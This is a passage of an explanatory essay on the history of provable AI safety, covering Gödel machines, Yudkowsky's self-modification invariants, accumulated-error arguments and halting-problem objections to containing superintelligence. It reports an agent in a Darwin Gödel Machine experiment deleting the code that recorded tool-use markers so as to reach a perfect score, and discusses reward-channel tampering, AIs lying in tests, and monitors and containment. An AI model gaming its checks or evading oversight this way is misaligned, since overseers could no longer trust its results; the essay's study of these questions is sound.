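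The more basic problem is that most useful changes come without a proof. Some proofs are easy. If a small edit doubles the speed of a subroutine, the machine may be able to prove that the edit is worth the time it takes. But whether a new way of exploring a city or learning a language will help depends on facts that no designer can write down as axioms. Schmidhuber accepted that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove. He didn't think this was a great loss, because if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". Yet people often adopt unproven improvements because they try them and find that they work. In a shorter version from 2005, *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, Schmidhuber left open which useful theorems a designer should add as axioms so that a practical machine would not have to prove them from scratch.

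### Replacing proof with tests

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, a paper on AI systems that design algorithms, notes that a feasible Gödel machine "remained elusive" until language models could act as agents. The best-known system of this kind, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), does not use proofs. They argued that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proven beneficial. They gave the example of a coding agent that acquires a new tool for running tests. The tool may help in one setup but confuse the agent in another, depending on the task and how the underlying model was trained.

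Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, which starts with only one. Each agent is a program wrapped around a language model, and it can edit the program but not the model. In each round the system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent reads the logs of its test runs, proposes a new feature, and edits its code to add it. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks and archives it if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

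After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Among other things, the agents learned to edit part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. The evolved code also helped a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5% of the tasks with it and 19.0% with the original agent's code. Twice in the best agent's ancestry, a change lowered the score before later changes raised it further, so a rule that kept only immediate improvements would have eliminated this lineage.

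The language model sometimes made up a tool call and its results instead of using the tool. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on how well they prevented this, using a detector that relied on markers the agent's code recorded whenever it really used a tool. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 by deleting the code that recorded the markers, against its instructions. Another, which had actually reduced the problem, scored 1.67.

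Requiring a proof would not have prevented this. Deleting the markers did raise the score, so a Gödel machine with that score as its utility could have proved the change useful and made it. Later systems in the same line do not use proofs either. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one of them, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which decides which agents to develop by measuring whole lines of descent, to approximate what a Gödel machine would prove.

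### Friendliness as an invariant

Yudkowsky wanted the theorem to be about safety. On 27 May 2004, an SL4 member called Metaqualia posted a chat between Yudkowsky and someone named James, who could not see how anyone could make an implementation "provably safe". Yudkowsky answered that one would start with a "well-specified abstract invariant" and construct a process that could be proved to obey it, not just one that was very likely to. Any new version of itself that the process constructed would also have to provably obey the invariant.

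This is the induction from Euclid's program, with versions of an AI in place of passes through a loop. If the first version obeys the invariant, and every version that obeys it builds only successors that do, then every version obeys it. The difficult part is that a successor is usually a new design rather than a copy, and each new design needs its own proof. Metaqualia left this out when paraphrasing the condition on successors as "a permission for the system to duplicate itself" while keeping its goal.

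James then asked how one proves that the invariant constrains the system's behaviour correctly in all cases. Yudkowsky conceded that an AI cannot be certain of its effects on the outside world, so a proof can maintain only a specification of behaviour in parts of reality "that you can control with near determinism, such as your own transistors". Redundant parts could make failure elsewhere extremely unlikely, but that is a claim about probabilities. On this account, the theorem would be about the AI's computations and would not show that nobody comes to harm.

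He thought the hard part was finding an invariant that would make the AI something people recognise as Friendly. His example resembles the mannequins from his dispute with Hibbard but makes a different point. An AI whose invariant is to produce smiling humans makes people happy at first, but once it is far more capable it "tiles the universe with little smiley faces", which satisfy the same invariant. The invariant holds throughout and the proof is sound, but the disaster still happens because the later AI can reach outcomes that the programmers never considered when they wrote the invariant.

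He told James that part of the trouble was that people cannot transfer their goals to an AI if they do not know what those goals are. He was trying to get around this by making the invariant refer to people, so that the AI's behaviour would depend on whatever goals human brains turned out to contain rather than on a list. The AI would stop extrapolating from those brains once its predictions became too chaotic. This approach fits his position in 2001, that an AI should preserve its disposition to look for the right goal rather than its current version of the goal. He admitted that his grasp of parts of the problem was slipping.

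Yudkowsky (2004) developed the proposal the same month in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay that suggested the AI should act on what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", wherever those wishes agree. The essay also ranked the tasks involved by difficulty. The hardest was designing a framework for invariants that would not automatically wipe out the human species, followed by choosing something nice for the AI to do. Yudkowsky called preserving an invariant through self-modification "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", a judgement he and his colleagues later had to withdraw.

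The essay lists easier ways to wipe out humanity. One is to build a system that changes itself by trial and error and has no fixed target, as in directed evolution. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes close to this, although it runs in a sandbox and changes only the code around a fixed model. Another way is to master provable self-improvement without learning how to choose an invariant that does what the programmer thinks it does, in which case proof would make the AI pursue the wrong goal more reliably.

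### The four problems of 2005

In *Technical definitions of FAI*, sent to SL4 on 21 January 2005, Yudkowsky (2005) proposed defining Friendliness as an invariant that provably holds for an optimizer (a system that steers towards a goal) however often it improves itself. He wanted a model of the AI that assigned essentially all its probability to Friendly outcomes, given the starting code, the starting data, and chips that behave as their designers describe. The model should also allow for faulty transistors and mistakes in the chip's description, and a single flipped bit should not be able to destroy the system. The AI would verify its own code against the model.

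Yudkowsky followed the definition with a warning about AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI chooses the actions it predicts will bring the most reward, and it needs unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky imagined a self-improving version that could be built, which people would reward by pressing a big green button. Its designers might prove that it will always obey the invariant "maximize reward channel". The AI might then change its reward channel so that the term refers to an internal counter, which it can increase as fast as it chooses. The counter still satisfies the formal definition, so the theorem remains true, "but you would have proved something unhelpful". If the AI left the channel alone, the outcome could be worse, because it would rearrange everything within its reach to keep the reward as high as possible, and the invariant would not require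 it to spare human lives. The same applies to a Gödel machine whose utility is the sum of its rewards.

Yudkowsky divided the work into four problems:

1. Specify a class of invariants for which someone can prove that a self-improving optimizer stays within the invariant.
2. Given such an invariant, design an optimizer that proves that it follows it.
3. Find a formal procedure for translating a human intention into an invariant.
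4. Intend something good.

A parenthesis in the second item allows the AI's proof to be conditional. For example, the proof could show that the AI stays stable if Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes a condition like this hard to avoid.

Most of the message is about translating intentions. A programmer pictures what the AI will do and writes an invariant meant to produce that behaviour, but only the programmer's fallible judgement connects the two. Yudkowsky wanted to "verify the invariant against the programmers" as well as the code against the invariant. The AI would study the whole process that led to its creation, including the programmers' thinking, and report anything a person would call a mistake. He also wanted the framework to apply to itself, so that the AI could confirm that the verification procedure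 was what people had intended.

He hoped for near-certainty about the transistors and perhaps 90% confidence about the programmers' intentions. If the invariant has a 10% chance of not expressing what the programmers meant, no proof about the code can make them more than 90% confident of getting what they meant. To find the mistakes, the AI also needs a correct account of what people count as a mistake, which is another human intention that someone has to translate. He wrote that he was still trying to figure this out.

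### Errors that accumulate

Proof covers only the AI's own computations, and even a perfect proof may preserve the wrong goal. Yudkowsky still insisted on it because the AI would change itself so many times.

Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, drew an analogy with computer chips. A chip may have 155 million transistors, and its manufacturer cannot patch it after selling it, so engineers prove parts of the design correct, with people guiding the proof and a machine verifying it. He pointed out that a formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten steps, although no person could be trusted to check the longer one by eye. The automatic provers of 2006 could not design and verify a whole chip alone because the number of possibilities grows too quickly. An AI that combined human-like invention with machine-like checking might be able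 to design and verify its own code. Yudkowsky presented this as one way that an AI could keep knowably stable goals through many changes.

Michael Wilson, who ran research at a small AI company, made the same argument on another mailing list, Singularity. He expected that any serious uncertainty that "compounds across self-modification steps" would soon make a safety theory useless for a rapidly improving AI. In the same exchange, Matt Mahoney said that the programmers must get the first AI right, that AI must get its successor right, and so on, without a mistake.

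The arithmetic is simple. Suppose each change has probability p of corrupting the goals, independently of the others, and no later change repairs the damage. The probability that the goals survive n changes is

> (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, they have a 90% chance of surviving 100 changes, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000, and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. For a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 changes, p would have to be about one in a million. For the same chance of surviving a billion changes, it would have to be about one in a hundred billion, and no amount of ordinary testing could establish a figure that low.

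Proof helps by making the risks depend on each other. If the same checker verifies every change against the same axioms, then a flaw in the checker or the axioms is one risk shared by all the changes. If the chance of such a flaw is 1%, the goals survive with probability 99%, whether the AI changes itself ten times or a billion times. (Random hardware faults are different, because each change brings a new chance of one. For those, the AI needs redundancy.)

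But the calculation also assumes that p stays the same. If p falls from one change to the next, the conclusion may not follow. If the risk at the i-th change is pᵢ, the probability of survival is the product of the factors (1 − pᵢ). This product stays above a fixed positive number, however many changes are made, if the sum of the risks is finite and no single change is certain to fail. The table compares three cases.

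| Risk at the i-th change | Survival after 10,000 changes | Survival after a billion changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 every time | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 0.001 / i | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| 0.001 / i² | 99.8% | 99.8% |

When the risk falls as 1/i, the sum of the risks is infinite and the probability of survival approaches zero, but it drops below one half only after more than 10³⁰⁰ changes. So an AI might keep its goals without proofs if each version checks its changes sufficiently better than the last.

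That is not absurd, since a more capable AI should be a better programmer. It might also repair earlier mistakes, which Wilson allowed for when he warned about flaws that the AI does not fix quickly and correctly. But a later version protects the goals it has, so if an early change has corrupted them, greater skill only helps it preserve the corrupted goals. In the two favourable rows of the table, most or much of the risk comes from the early changes, which the least capable versions make. Nobody in these exchanges had evidence about how p would behave in a real system.

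Wilson preferred provable Friendliness with many layers of redundancy. If a full proof turned out to be impossibly difficult, he would use provable constraints to narrow the AI's range of possible behaviour, then estimate, perhaps with experiments, how likely it was to stay Friendly within that range. He disliked relying on such an estimate because people make serious mistakes about probability and because the estimate is hard to extend across self-modification.

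### Mahoney and Luke on definitions and tests

In October 2009 an SL4 member called Luke posted a to-do list for building a strong and friendly AI. One would write down the requirements, develop automated tests for friendliness and intelligence, and refine prototypes until one passed. (In the same year, list members argued over whether the halting problem rules out a proof of Friendliness.)

Mahoney (2009) replied that the list failed from the start because the definition of Friendliness was too big. He wrote that Friendliness means roughly doing what people want, and settling conflicts as an ideal market without secrets would. A full definition must therefore describe what 10¹⁰ people want and know. He estimated that each person knows about 10⁷ bits that nobody else knows, which makes 10¹⁷ bits in all. Luke found this impossible to work with and hoped for something nearer 10⁵. He added that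 a programmer often needs to know only an object's interface, meaning how other programs interact with it, and can leave its internal details to someone else.

Mahoney had also given a short definition, but admitted that it was "cheating" because it pointed to human brains instead of describing their contents. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on this kind of pointing, with an invariant that specifies where to find human wishes. The AI would collect the 10¹⁷ bits later. Mahoney's figure is therefore an estimate of how much an AI has to learn, and the specification can be far smaller.

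Mahoney's better objection to pointing was that Coherent Extrapolated Volition does not define "human". It leaves open whether embryos, animals, people in comas and future mixtures of people and software count. He thought that a complete definition had to answer such questions, but that people had only opinions about them, based on culture. A short definition that points to the wrong set of beings is still wrong. An AI that can create new kinds of beings will also meet the borderline cases sooner than its designers did.

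He also argued that nobody can test the intelligence of something smarter than themselves, because they would not know whether its answers were right, and that an AI might lie in a test of friendliness. Luke answered with two examples. The first used RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. The tester gives the AI a public key and an encrypted message and asks for the private key, which may take enormous computing power to find but is quick to check. In the second, the AI must use a laboratory full of standard ingredients to make a drug that will give Luke a psychedelic trip, and he would grade the answer an hour after taking it.

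Mahoney asked what Luke would do if the AI answered that it could not find the key for 10¹⁰⁰ years because no faster method exists. Luke could not tell whether that was true. Mahoney added that nobody knows whether any class of problems is hard to solve but easy to check, and that even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show which NP-complete problems are hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can solve quickly. Mahoney's last point was wrong, because a fast method for any NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for all of them. If P ≠ NP, every NP-complete problem is therefore hard in the worst case.

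He was right that no one had proved P ≠ NP, but a tester only needs to be able to check an answer easily, even if no one has proved that the problem is hard. If the AI replies that it cannot find the key, the tester can give it no credit, as with a checker that outputs "unknown". Luke's reply therefore works for mathematical proofs, which a small program can check however clever their author was, but not for every question. His drug test would pass a substance that gives him a trip within the hour and damages his liver a month later. No one can check the bare answer "this AI is friendly" either. The AI would have to supply a proof that it meets a specification, and people would still have to judge the specification.

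### Goertzel's objection and three meanings of "provably Friendly"

Goertzel, who was by then building an AI system called OpenCog, objected to the idea that only a provably Friendly AI could be safe. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, complained that he could find no clear argument for this idea, so he constructed one. In his version, an advanced AI built without a provably Friendly architecture would probably improve itself very fast. It would then probably end up as one of the vast majority of possible minds, whose goals do not fit complex and fragile human values closely enough to keep people happy or alive. Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows from the premises but did not accept the premises.

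Even someone who expects rapid improvement can doubt the step about possible minds. Engineers build a mind on purpose, train it among people, and discard versions that behave badly, rather than picking one at random. The danger of most possible minds therefore does not by itself show that theirs will probably be dangerous. The accumulated-error argument was meant to answer this objection by showing that an AI that starts out well would still drift as it changed itself. It succeeds only if the risk per change falls too slowly to keep the total risk low.

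Goertzel also objected that a proof of safety would belong to the mathematical theory of computation, whereas a real computer is a physical object. A proof based on today's physics might not apply once people's understanding of physics changes. On LessWrong, an online forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, a commenter replied that Goertzel had misread the goal. As the commenter understood it, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to prove to itself that a change would preserve its values, and did not expect designers to rigorously prove that the AI was harmless.

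A later LessWrong discussion separated three things that "provably Friendly" can mean:

- People can prove, without the help of a superintelligence, that a superintelligent AI is or will be Friendly.
- The AI can prove to itself that it is Friendly, for example before it makes a major edit to its own code. People may be unable to understand the proof.
- The AI can prove to people that it is Friendly. The proof has to be sound, and it has to persuade them because it is sound and not because the AI is good at persuading.

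Much of the dispute came from mixing these up. Goertzel's point about physics is strongest against a claim to have proved in advance that an AI will be harmless in the world. It is weaker against an AI that checks its own edits, because a new theory of particles is unlikely to change what a transistor does. The accumulated-error argument supports only checking edits. An AI could prove that every change preserves its values even if nobody had shown that those values were good, so the designers still need some other reason to trust the first version.

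Mahoney worried that an AI trying to convince people might lie to them. With a proof checker, people no longer have to follow ten billion steps or trust the AI that wrote them, but they do have to understand what the theorem states. The commenter who drew the distinctions doubted that this kind of proof would play a major role, because most people who wanted an AI to learn its values from humans were not relying on it.

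### A weaker safeguard with a better chance

Some critics agreed that a provably Friendly AI would be safer but still thought the plan was a mistake. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, told Yudkowsky in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that a group trying to solve Friendliness before building an AI would probably finish after its rivals, because it was attempting a harder problem with fewer of the available methods. He thought the first powerful AI was likely to be the one that mattered and that a provably safe design would be of little use "if we're already dead", so he preferred to make that first AI as safe as possible.

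Vladimir Nesov replied that provability "is about knowing what you are doing". He would call something a design for Friendly AI if there was good reason to think it had a 1% chance of working, and would deploy it if disaster was otherwise 99.9% likely. He rejected a vague feeling that some precaution might help. He compared the problem to guessing a 150-bit key, where someone who knows 100 bits gains nothing by finding ten more unless they also find the other forty.

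The comparison assumes that partial safety is worth nothing, and Legg disputed this. Another commenter thought it common sense that outcomes would range in desirability. Every improvement helps if an AI with mostly good values does mostly good things, but Nesov is closer to the truth if the AI pursues its incomplete values to an extreme, as in the smiley-face example.

*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a LessWrong post that Kaj Sotala helped to write and that Yudkowsky replied to around January 2013, put numbers on the same disagreement. It compared a plan that has a 10% chance of achieving complete safety with one that has a 40% chance of achieving a 40% promise of safety. Taken at face value, the first plan gives a 10% chance of a good outcome and the second gives 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The post added that a proof of Friendliness might be wrong, and that any real implementation would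 involve compromises that the proof did not cover. Even a provably Friendly design would therefore need the kind of safeguards people would want for an unproven one.

Yudkowsky did not accept the 40%. He had seen many ideas that their inventors thought might have a 40% chance of working, but that he knew had none. The modest plan is better only if its promise of safety exceeds 25%, since 0.4 × 0.25 is 10%. He said his aim was to avoid an independent chance of failure at each of perhaps a billion self-modifications, not to achieve perfect safety. He thought this was possible because the early modifications take place on a chip, which behaves almost deterministically. He argued that anyone content with a 40% solution would never examine the problem closely enough to find out that the real figure was close to zero.

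A defender of the post answered that it had already granted this for an AI that improves itself explosively. The disagreement was over whether such an explosion must soon follow the first general AI. If progress were slower, imperfect safeguards might hold long enough for others to finish a better design.

Commenters also proposed combining several imperfect safeguards so that an error in one would not be fatal. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, all three fail together only once in a thousand times. In a long series of self-modifications, by contrast, independent errors make failure more likely, because each modification adds another chance of a fatal one. One sceptic expected a superhuman AI to find a single weakness that defeats every layer at once, in which case three safeguards would be hardly better than one. Yudkowsky thought tripwires and human monitors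 were useful only for learning early that an approach was unsafe and had to be abandoned. He expected careless developers to fix the fault they had found and carry on instead.

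## The halting-problem objection, from 1999 to 2026

Goertzel and Legg doubted that AI needed a proof of safety, or that one was worth waiting for. Other critics argued that the halting problem makes such a proof impossible. People have raised this objection since at least 1999 to support several claims, some of which are true.

### A search that never ends

In *Objective morality*, a message to the Extropians list, Clark (1999) asked readers to suppose that an objective morality exists but that no one can prove it. An AI investigating this would never find a proof, or a counterexample, because none exists. If its designer had given the question priority over everything else, the AI would search forever. Clark added that the designer might not even be able to prove the search futile. He concluded that it would be unwise to hardwire an AI to keep working on any problem until it finds an answer.

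This is good advice and easy to follow, since the designer can limit the search to an hour a day or a fixed amount of computing time. The AI may then stop one second before it would have found the answer, and because of the halting problem, no general rule can always prevent this. Usually the only consequence is that the AI goes without an answer, but if its safety depends on that answer, it needs something safe to do in the meantime.

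*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) relies on a similar argument, that because of the halting problem, no computational system can determine in advance whether it will find a solution or search indefinitely. But the halting problem rules out only a method that works for every search. A few lines of proof show in advance that Euclid's program, for example, will finish.

### Powell's finite computer

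In October 2009, on the SL4 list, Clark turned the argument against minds with fixed goals. Another member, Robin Lee Powell, understood him to be worried that such a mind would pursue a hopeless task forever, while a mind whose goals could change would get bored and stop.

Powell (2009), in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, answered with a theorem about real computers. If a computer has finite memory and receives no outside input, one can in principle always tell whether a program running on it halts. Let N be the number of possible configurations of the processor and memory. If the program has not halted after N + 1 steps, it must have been in some configuration twice, so it will repeat the same steps forever. The checker in the first section also used this rule, but stopped after a thousand steps. With a limit of N + 1 steps, it would never output "unknown".

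In a message that Powell quoted, Clark had argued that a real computer must be limited because even a computer with unlimited memory is. This doesn't follow, because a method for finite computers has fewer cases to handle and so can exist even though a method for unlimited memory cannot.

The theorem is right, but Powell miscounted the configurations by taking the number of possible states of a memory to be the square of its number of bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of states, so n bits have 2ⁿ states. One kilobyte, or 8,192 bits, has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, whereas Powell's formula gives about 67 million.

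The mistake matters because Powell used the figure to argue that the method was practical. A single function might need a few mebibytes of memory, which Powell thought would mean "terabytes or less of possible states", few enough to list on a disk. One mebibyte is about 8.4 million bits, and the square of that is about 70 trillion, so Powell's conclusion does follow from the wrong formula. The correct number of states for one mebibyte has about 2.5 million digits. A checker could count steps instead of storing the states, but no computer could ever run that many steps. Powell quoted a warning from the paper that presented the theorem, which was that N is usually too large for the result to yield a practical algorithm, but disagreed with it.

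Powell also suggested building a program from parts that people can reason about separately. The programmer keeps input, output and randomness apart from everything else, as the programming language Haskell more or less does automatically. The programmer then checks the smallest components, and substitutes simple stand-ins for them when checking the components that combine them.

Checking components separately can take far less work than checking the whole program at once. If a program has ten components with 20 bits of memory each, separate checks cover about ten million states in all, while checking the whole program at once could mean covering 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. Separate checks are enough only if the components affect each other solely in ways those checks allow for. If even one component has too many states to list, a proof can replace the list, as it did for Euclid's program.

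Powell also pointed out that a program can give up on a task without changing its goals. Powell wrote that a mind that repeats a futile attempt forever isn't a "fixed goal mind", "it's a moron". One part of a program can detect that another is making no progress and try something else in pursuit of the same goal, so the halting problem is no argument against goal stability.

### Rice's theorem and the choice of program

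Mark Waser and Peter Rothman, two critics of provably Friendly AI, raised a version of the objection that uses Rice's theorem. If Friendliness is a non-trivial property of a program's input-output behaviour, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is Friendly.

The usual answer is that designers choose which program to write. They normally have a reason to expect that it will do what it should, and can try to turn that reason into a proof that a machine can check. If they cannot supply a proof, nobody has to run the program. If an AI designs its own successor, people could likewise demand a proof before they switch the successor on. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the proof checker never has to determine whether a program without a proof is safe.

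Well-written programs can defeat analysis too, although some people say that only badly written ones do. A program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture can be short and clear, but proving whether it halts would settle the conjecture. A program can be safe even if no one knows whether it halts. The Goldbach program's author can prove, for example, that it never deletes a file, because it contains no instruction that could delete one.

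### Harm that depends on halting

The objection reached a much wider audience in January 2021, when Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that computability theory makes it impossible in principle to fully contain a superintelligence. Their 2016 preprint sets out the argument in detail.

They define a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the output. R must be able to simulate any Turing machine. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure Harm(R, D) that always finishes and correctly determines whether running R on D harms humans.

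To show that no such procedure exists, they take any Turing machine T with input I and construct this program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans is an instruction that harms people and finishes in finite time. Running T harms nobody because a Turing machine is isolated from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts on I, and is harmless if T runs forever. If Harm worked for every program and input, one could apply it to HaltHarm to find out whether any given T halts on I, which no algorithm can do.

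This proof is correct. It rules out a procedure that judges every program, but the conclusion about containing a superintelligence needs further assumptions. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine and that its programming language contains HarmHumans. But a program can be capable of simulating any Turing machine without ever causing harm. Without its last line, HaltHarm still runs any T on any I, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether it finishes, yet by their own assumption about Turing machines it never harms anyone.

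Their definition of containment also requires the control strategy to allow everything harmless, so the theorem does not rule out a strategy that blocks whatever it cannot prove harmless. Such a strategy would sometimes block a safe action, but it could still prevent all the harm that the definition covers.

Alfonseca and colleagues considered and rejected limiting the AI to programs that people can verify. They wrote that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would take in the state of the world and work on epidemics, poverty and climate change. Their account of verification may fairly describe the tools of the time, but it does not follow from the theorem. Curing a disease does not require a program that harms people as soon as an arbitrary calculation ends.

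The preprint also compared the task with analysing small Turing machines. In 2016, about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved, because people believed they would run forever but could not prove it. Alfonseca and colleagues thought a superintelligence would be harder to analyse. It probably would be, but the proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value has since settled which five-state machines halt, even though no general method exists for deciding whether a Turing machine halts.

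CSER replied in February 2021, after many press summaries had presented the paper as a refutation of safe AI. It distinguished arbitrary programs from particular ones, and also argued that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. CSER noted that a person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but people choose what to calculate for a reason, and we would hardly call them "unpredictable in principle". It added that AI systems could still be very hard to predict in practice because they are complex, and considered this a great potential source of risk.

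*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) nevertheless argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. CSER's reply had already answered this kind of inference with a counterexample, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. The program's behaviour is easy to predict even if it is written in a language that can express any computation.

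CSER's suggestion is harder to follow for AI agents that write and run their own code, because nobody chooses that code in advance. Developers can still run that code with a time limit and without access to anything dangerous. They would then have to prove that the program enforcing these restrictions, which they wrote themselves, works whatever the agent's code does.

### Outputs and how a machine produces them

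In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), Matthew Fox, a physicist at the University of Colorado, questions whether Rice's theorem applies to safety at all. Fox defines a trait as any set of Turing machines. A trait is semantic if, whenever it includes one machine, it also includes every other machine that computes the same function. Otherwise it is syntactic. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic trait, but it leaves open whether a given syntactic trait is decidable. For example, having exactly ten states is a syntactic trait that anyone can check by counting.

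Fox argues that the traits people want from AI are probably syntactic. A contained machine, for example, must not leak secrets while it computes. A machine that writes a secret in its memory, erases it and then gives a harmless answer fails this requirement, because someone might read its memory. Another machine that always gives the same answers might pass. Morality can also depend on speed. In Fox's example, a self-driving bus carrying twenty schoolchildren has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. A machine that makes the right choice too late is not acting morally, even if it computes the same function as a faster one.

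Some syntactic traits are undecidable too. Fox proves this for any trait shared by all the machines for one or more functions and by at least one, but only finitely many, of the machines for other functions. He concludes that containment and morality need more precise definitions before anyone can determine whether either is decidable. He accepts that Alfonseca and colleagues would be right about containment if it depended only on outputs.

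He gives them too little credit, because HaltHarm does not rely on Rice's theorem. A program that simulates T on I without leaking anything and then prints a secret is contained, even in Fox's sense, only if T never halts on I. So no algorithm can decide containment for every program, whether containment is a semantic or a syntactic trait.

Fox's emphasis on time and memory is more useful to specification writers, because anyone can check whether a program meets a deadline on a single input by running it until the deadline passes. Showing that it meets the deadline on every input still takes a proof.

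### AI built to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accepted that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and looked for kinds of AI where the question is decidable. They assumed the existence of a judge function, a program that takes an AI's input and output and returns True if the output is acceptable. An AI counts as aligned if the judge returns True for every input.

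Rice's theorem makes alignment undecidable for arbitrary programs. But designers can start with a few models and operations that they have proved to be aligned, and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. They can build infinitely many AIs this way, all guaranteed to be aligned. This approach resembles Powell's proposal, except that the designers prove that each part is aligned instead of testing it exhaustively.

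An ordinary neural network always halts, because each pass from input to output consists of a fixed number of simple operations. If its input has L bits, one could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each output. In practice, Powell's problem arises again, because a thousand characters of text, at eight bits each, allow 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸.

A filter avoids the need to try them all. The judge checks each output of the network, and if the judge returns False, the system replaces the output with one that the judge accepts. The proof that the combined system always satisfies the judge is short and requires no understanding of the network. It requires only that the network and the judge both halt and that an acceptable substitute exists for every input. The filter makes the system slower, and less useful whenever it uses the substitute. Melo and colleagues note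 that the main difficulty in practice is writing the judge.

Loops can undo the guarantee. A language model generates text until it produces an end marker, which might never happen, so developers set a maximum length. An agent calls the model repeatedly, and this outer loop may run forever even if every call finishes. A judge that sees only one output at a time may also miss harm that takes many steps, each acceptable alone.

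Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a certain number of steps. They also suggest subtracting from the reward a penalty for elapsed time that eventually exceeds any possible reward. The counter is the stronger safeguard because it stops the system whatever its goal is, while the penalty works only if the system acts to maximise the reward minus the penalty.

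They emphasise that a system that halts need not be aligned, and that halting only makes alignment decidable. Even this is true only if the input size is limited. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs some Turing machine T for n steps, and causes harm if T has halted by then. The program finishes for every n, but it causes harm for some n if and only if T eventually halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every T.

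### A program that contains its own checker

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, used similar reasoning to compare AI systems with people. Their definitions are:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it can solve every instance of a task for which a human has a provably correct solution.

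They prove that no system can be all three. In the simplest case, the system A always finishes and involves no chance, and its task is to determine whether programs are well-behaved, meaning that they halt on every input. Consider this program:

```
Gödel_program:
    if A(Gödel_program) = "well-behaved":
        loop forever
    else:
        return 0
```

If A outputs "well-behaved", the program loops forever, making the answer false. A safe system therefore cannot give that answer, so the program returns 0 and stops. Anyone who trusts A can conclude from this that the program is well-behaved, but A can never output the correct answer.

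The program is close to the one in the first section that forces a reliable checker to output "unknown". The comparison with people is new, but it is not quite equal, because the people start from the assumption that A never makes a false claim. Another system, B, could start from the same assumption and solve the problem as easily, although one could then write a similar program about B. It is also unclear whether people are exempt from this limit. Philosophers have used Gödel's theorem before to argue that human minds surpass machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan mention the standard objection that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound.

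Their results also cover other properties and weaker requirements. If a system always finishes and never enters a harmful state itself, it cannot at once be safe, trusted and an AGI at the task of determining whether programs enter harmful states. A limit also applies when the question is restricted to finite time. For any number of steps T, there is a program with a short proof that it does not halt within T steps, but the system has to run for almost T steps to give this answer. A system that only has to estimate the probability of halting to within 0.25 also fails on this kind of program. Some program halts with a probability of at least 99%, but the system must decline to give an estimate for it.

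The 2026 revision, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, calls the first property "accuracy" instead of "safety". This name is better because a robot that makes no claims would be "safe" under the original definition even if it drove into a crowd. The third property became "human-level reasoning", which is still a very strict requirement because a system fails it by missing a single problem that a human can provably solve. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

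### Systems that rewrite themselves

In June 2026 *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, by Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita of Jaume I University in Spain, extended the objection to AI that modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) starts with a system that does not change. He argues that no algorithm for certifying a highly expressive AGI can be at once infallible (it never errs), complete (it always gives a verdict) and tractable (it finishes in a reasonable time).

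He agrees with Melo and colleagues that exhaustive search can decide whether a particular finite system is safe, though in the worst case the search would take far too long. But he objects that an AGI needs a guarantee for every finite hardware configuration it might run on. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure, let alone decide whether a given sentence is one of them.

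This argument makes the same mistake of treating a question about one program as a question about all programs. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a single method that works for every sentence, but a designer only needs to prove one sentence about one design. Such a proof can cover systems of every size, just as the proof about Euclid's program covers numbers of every size.

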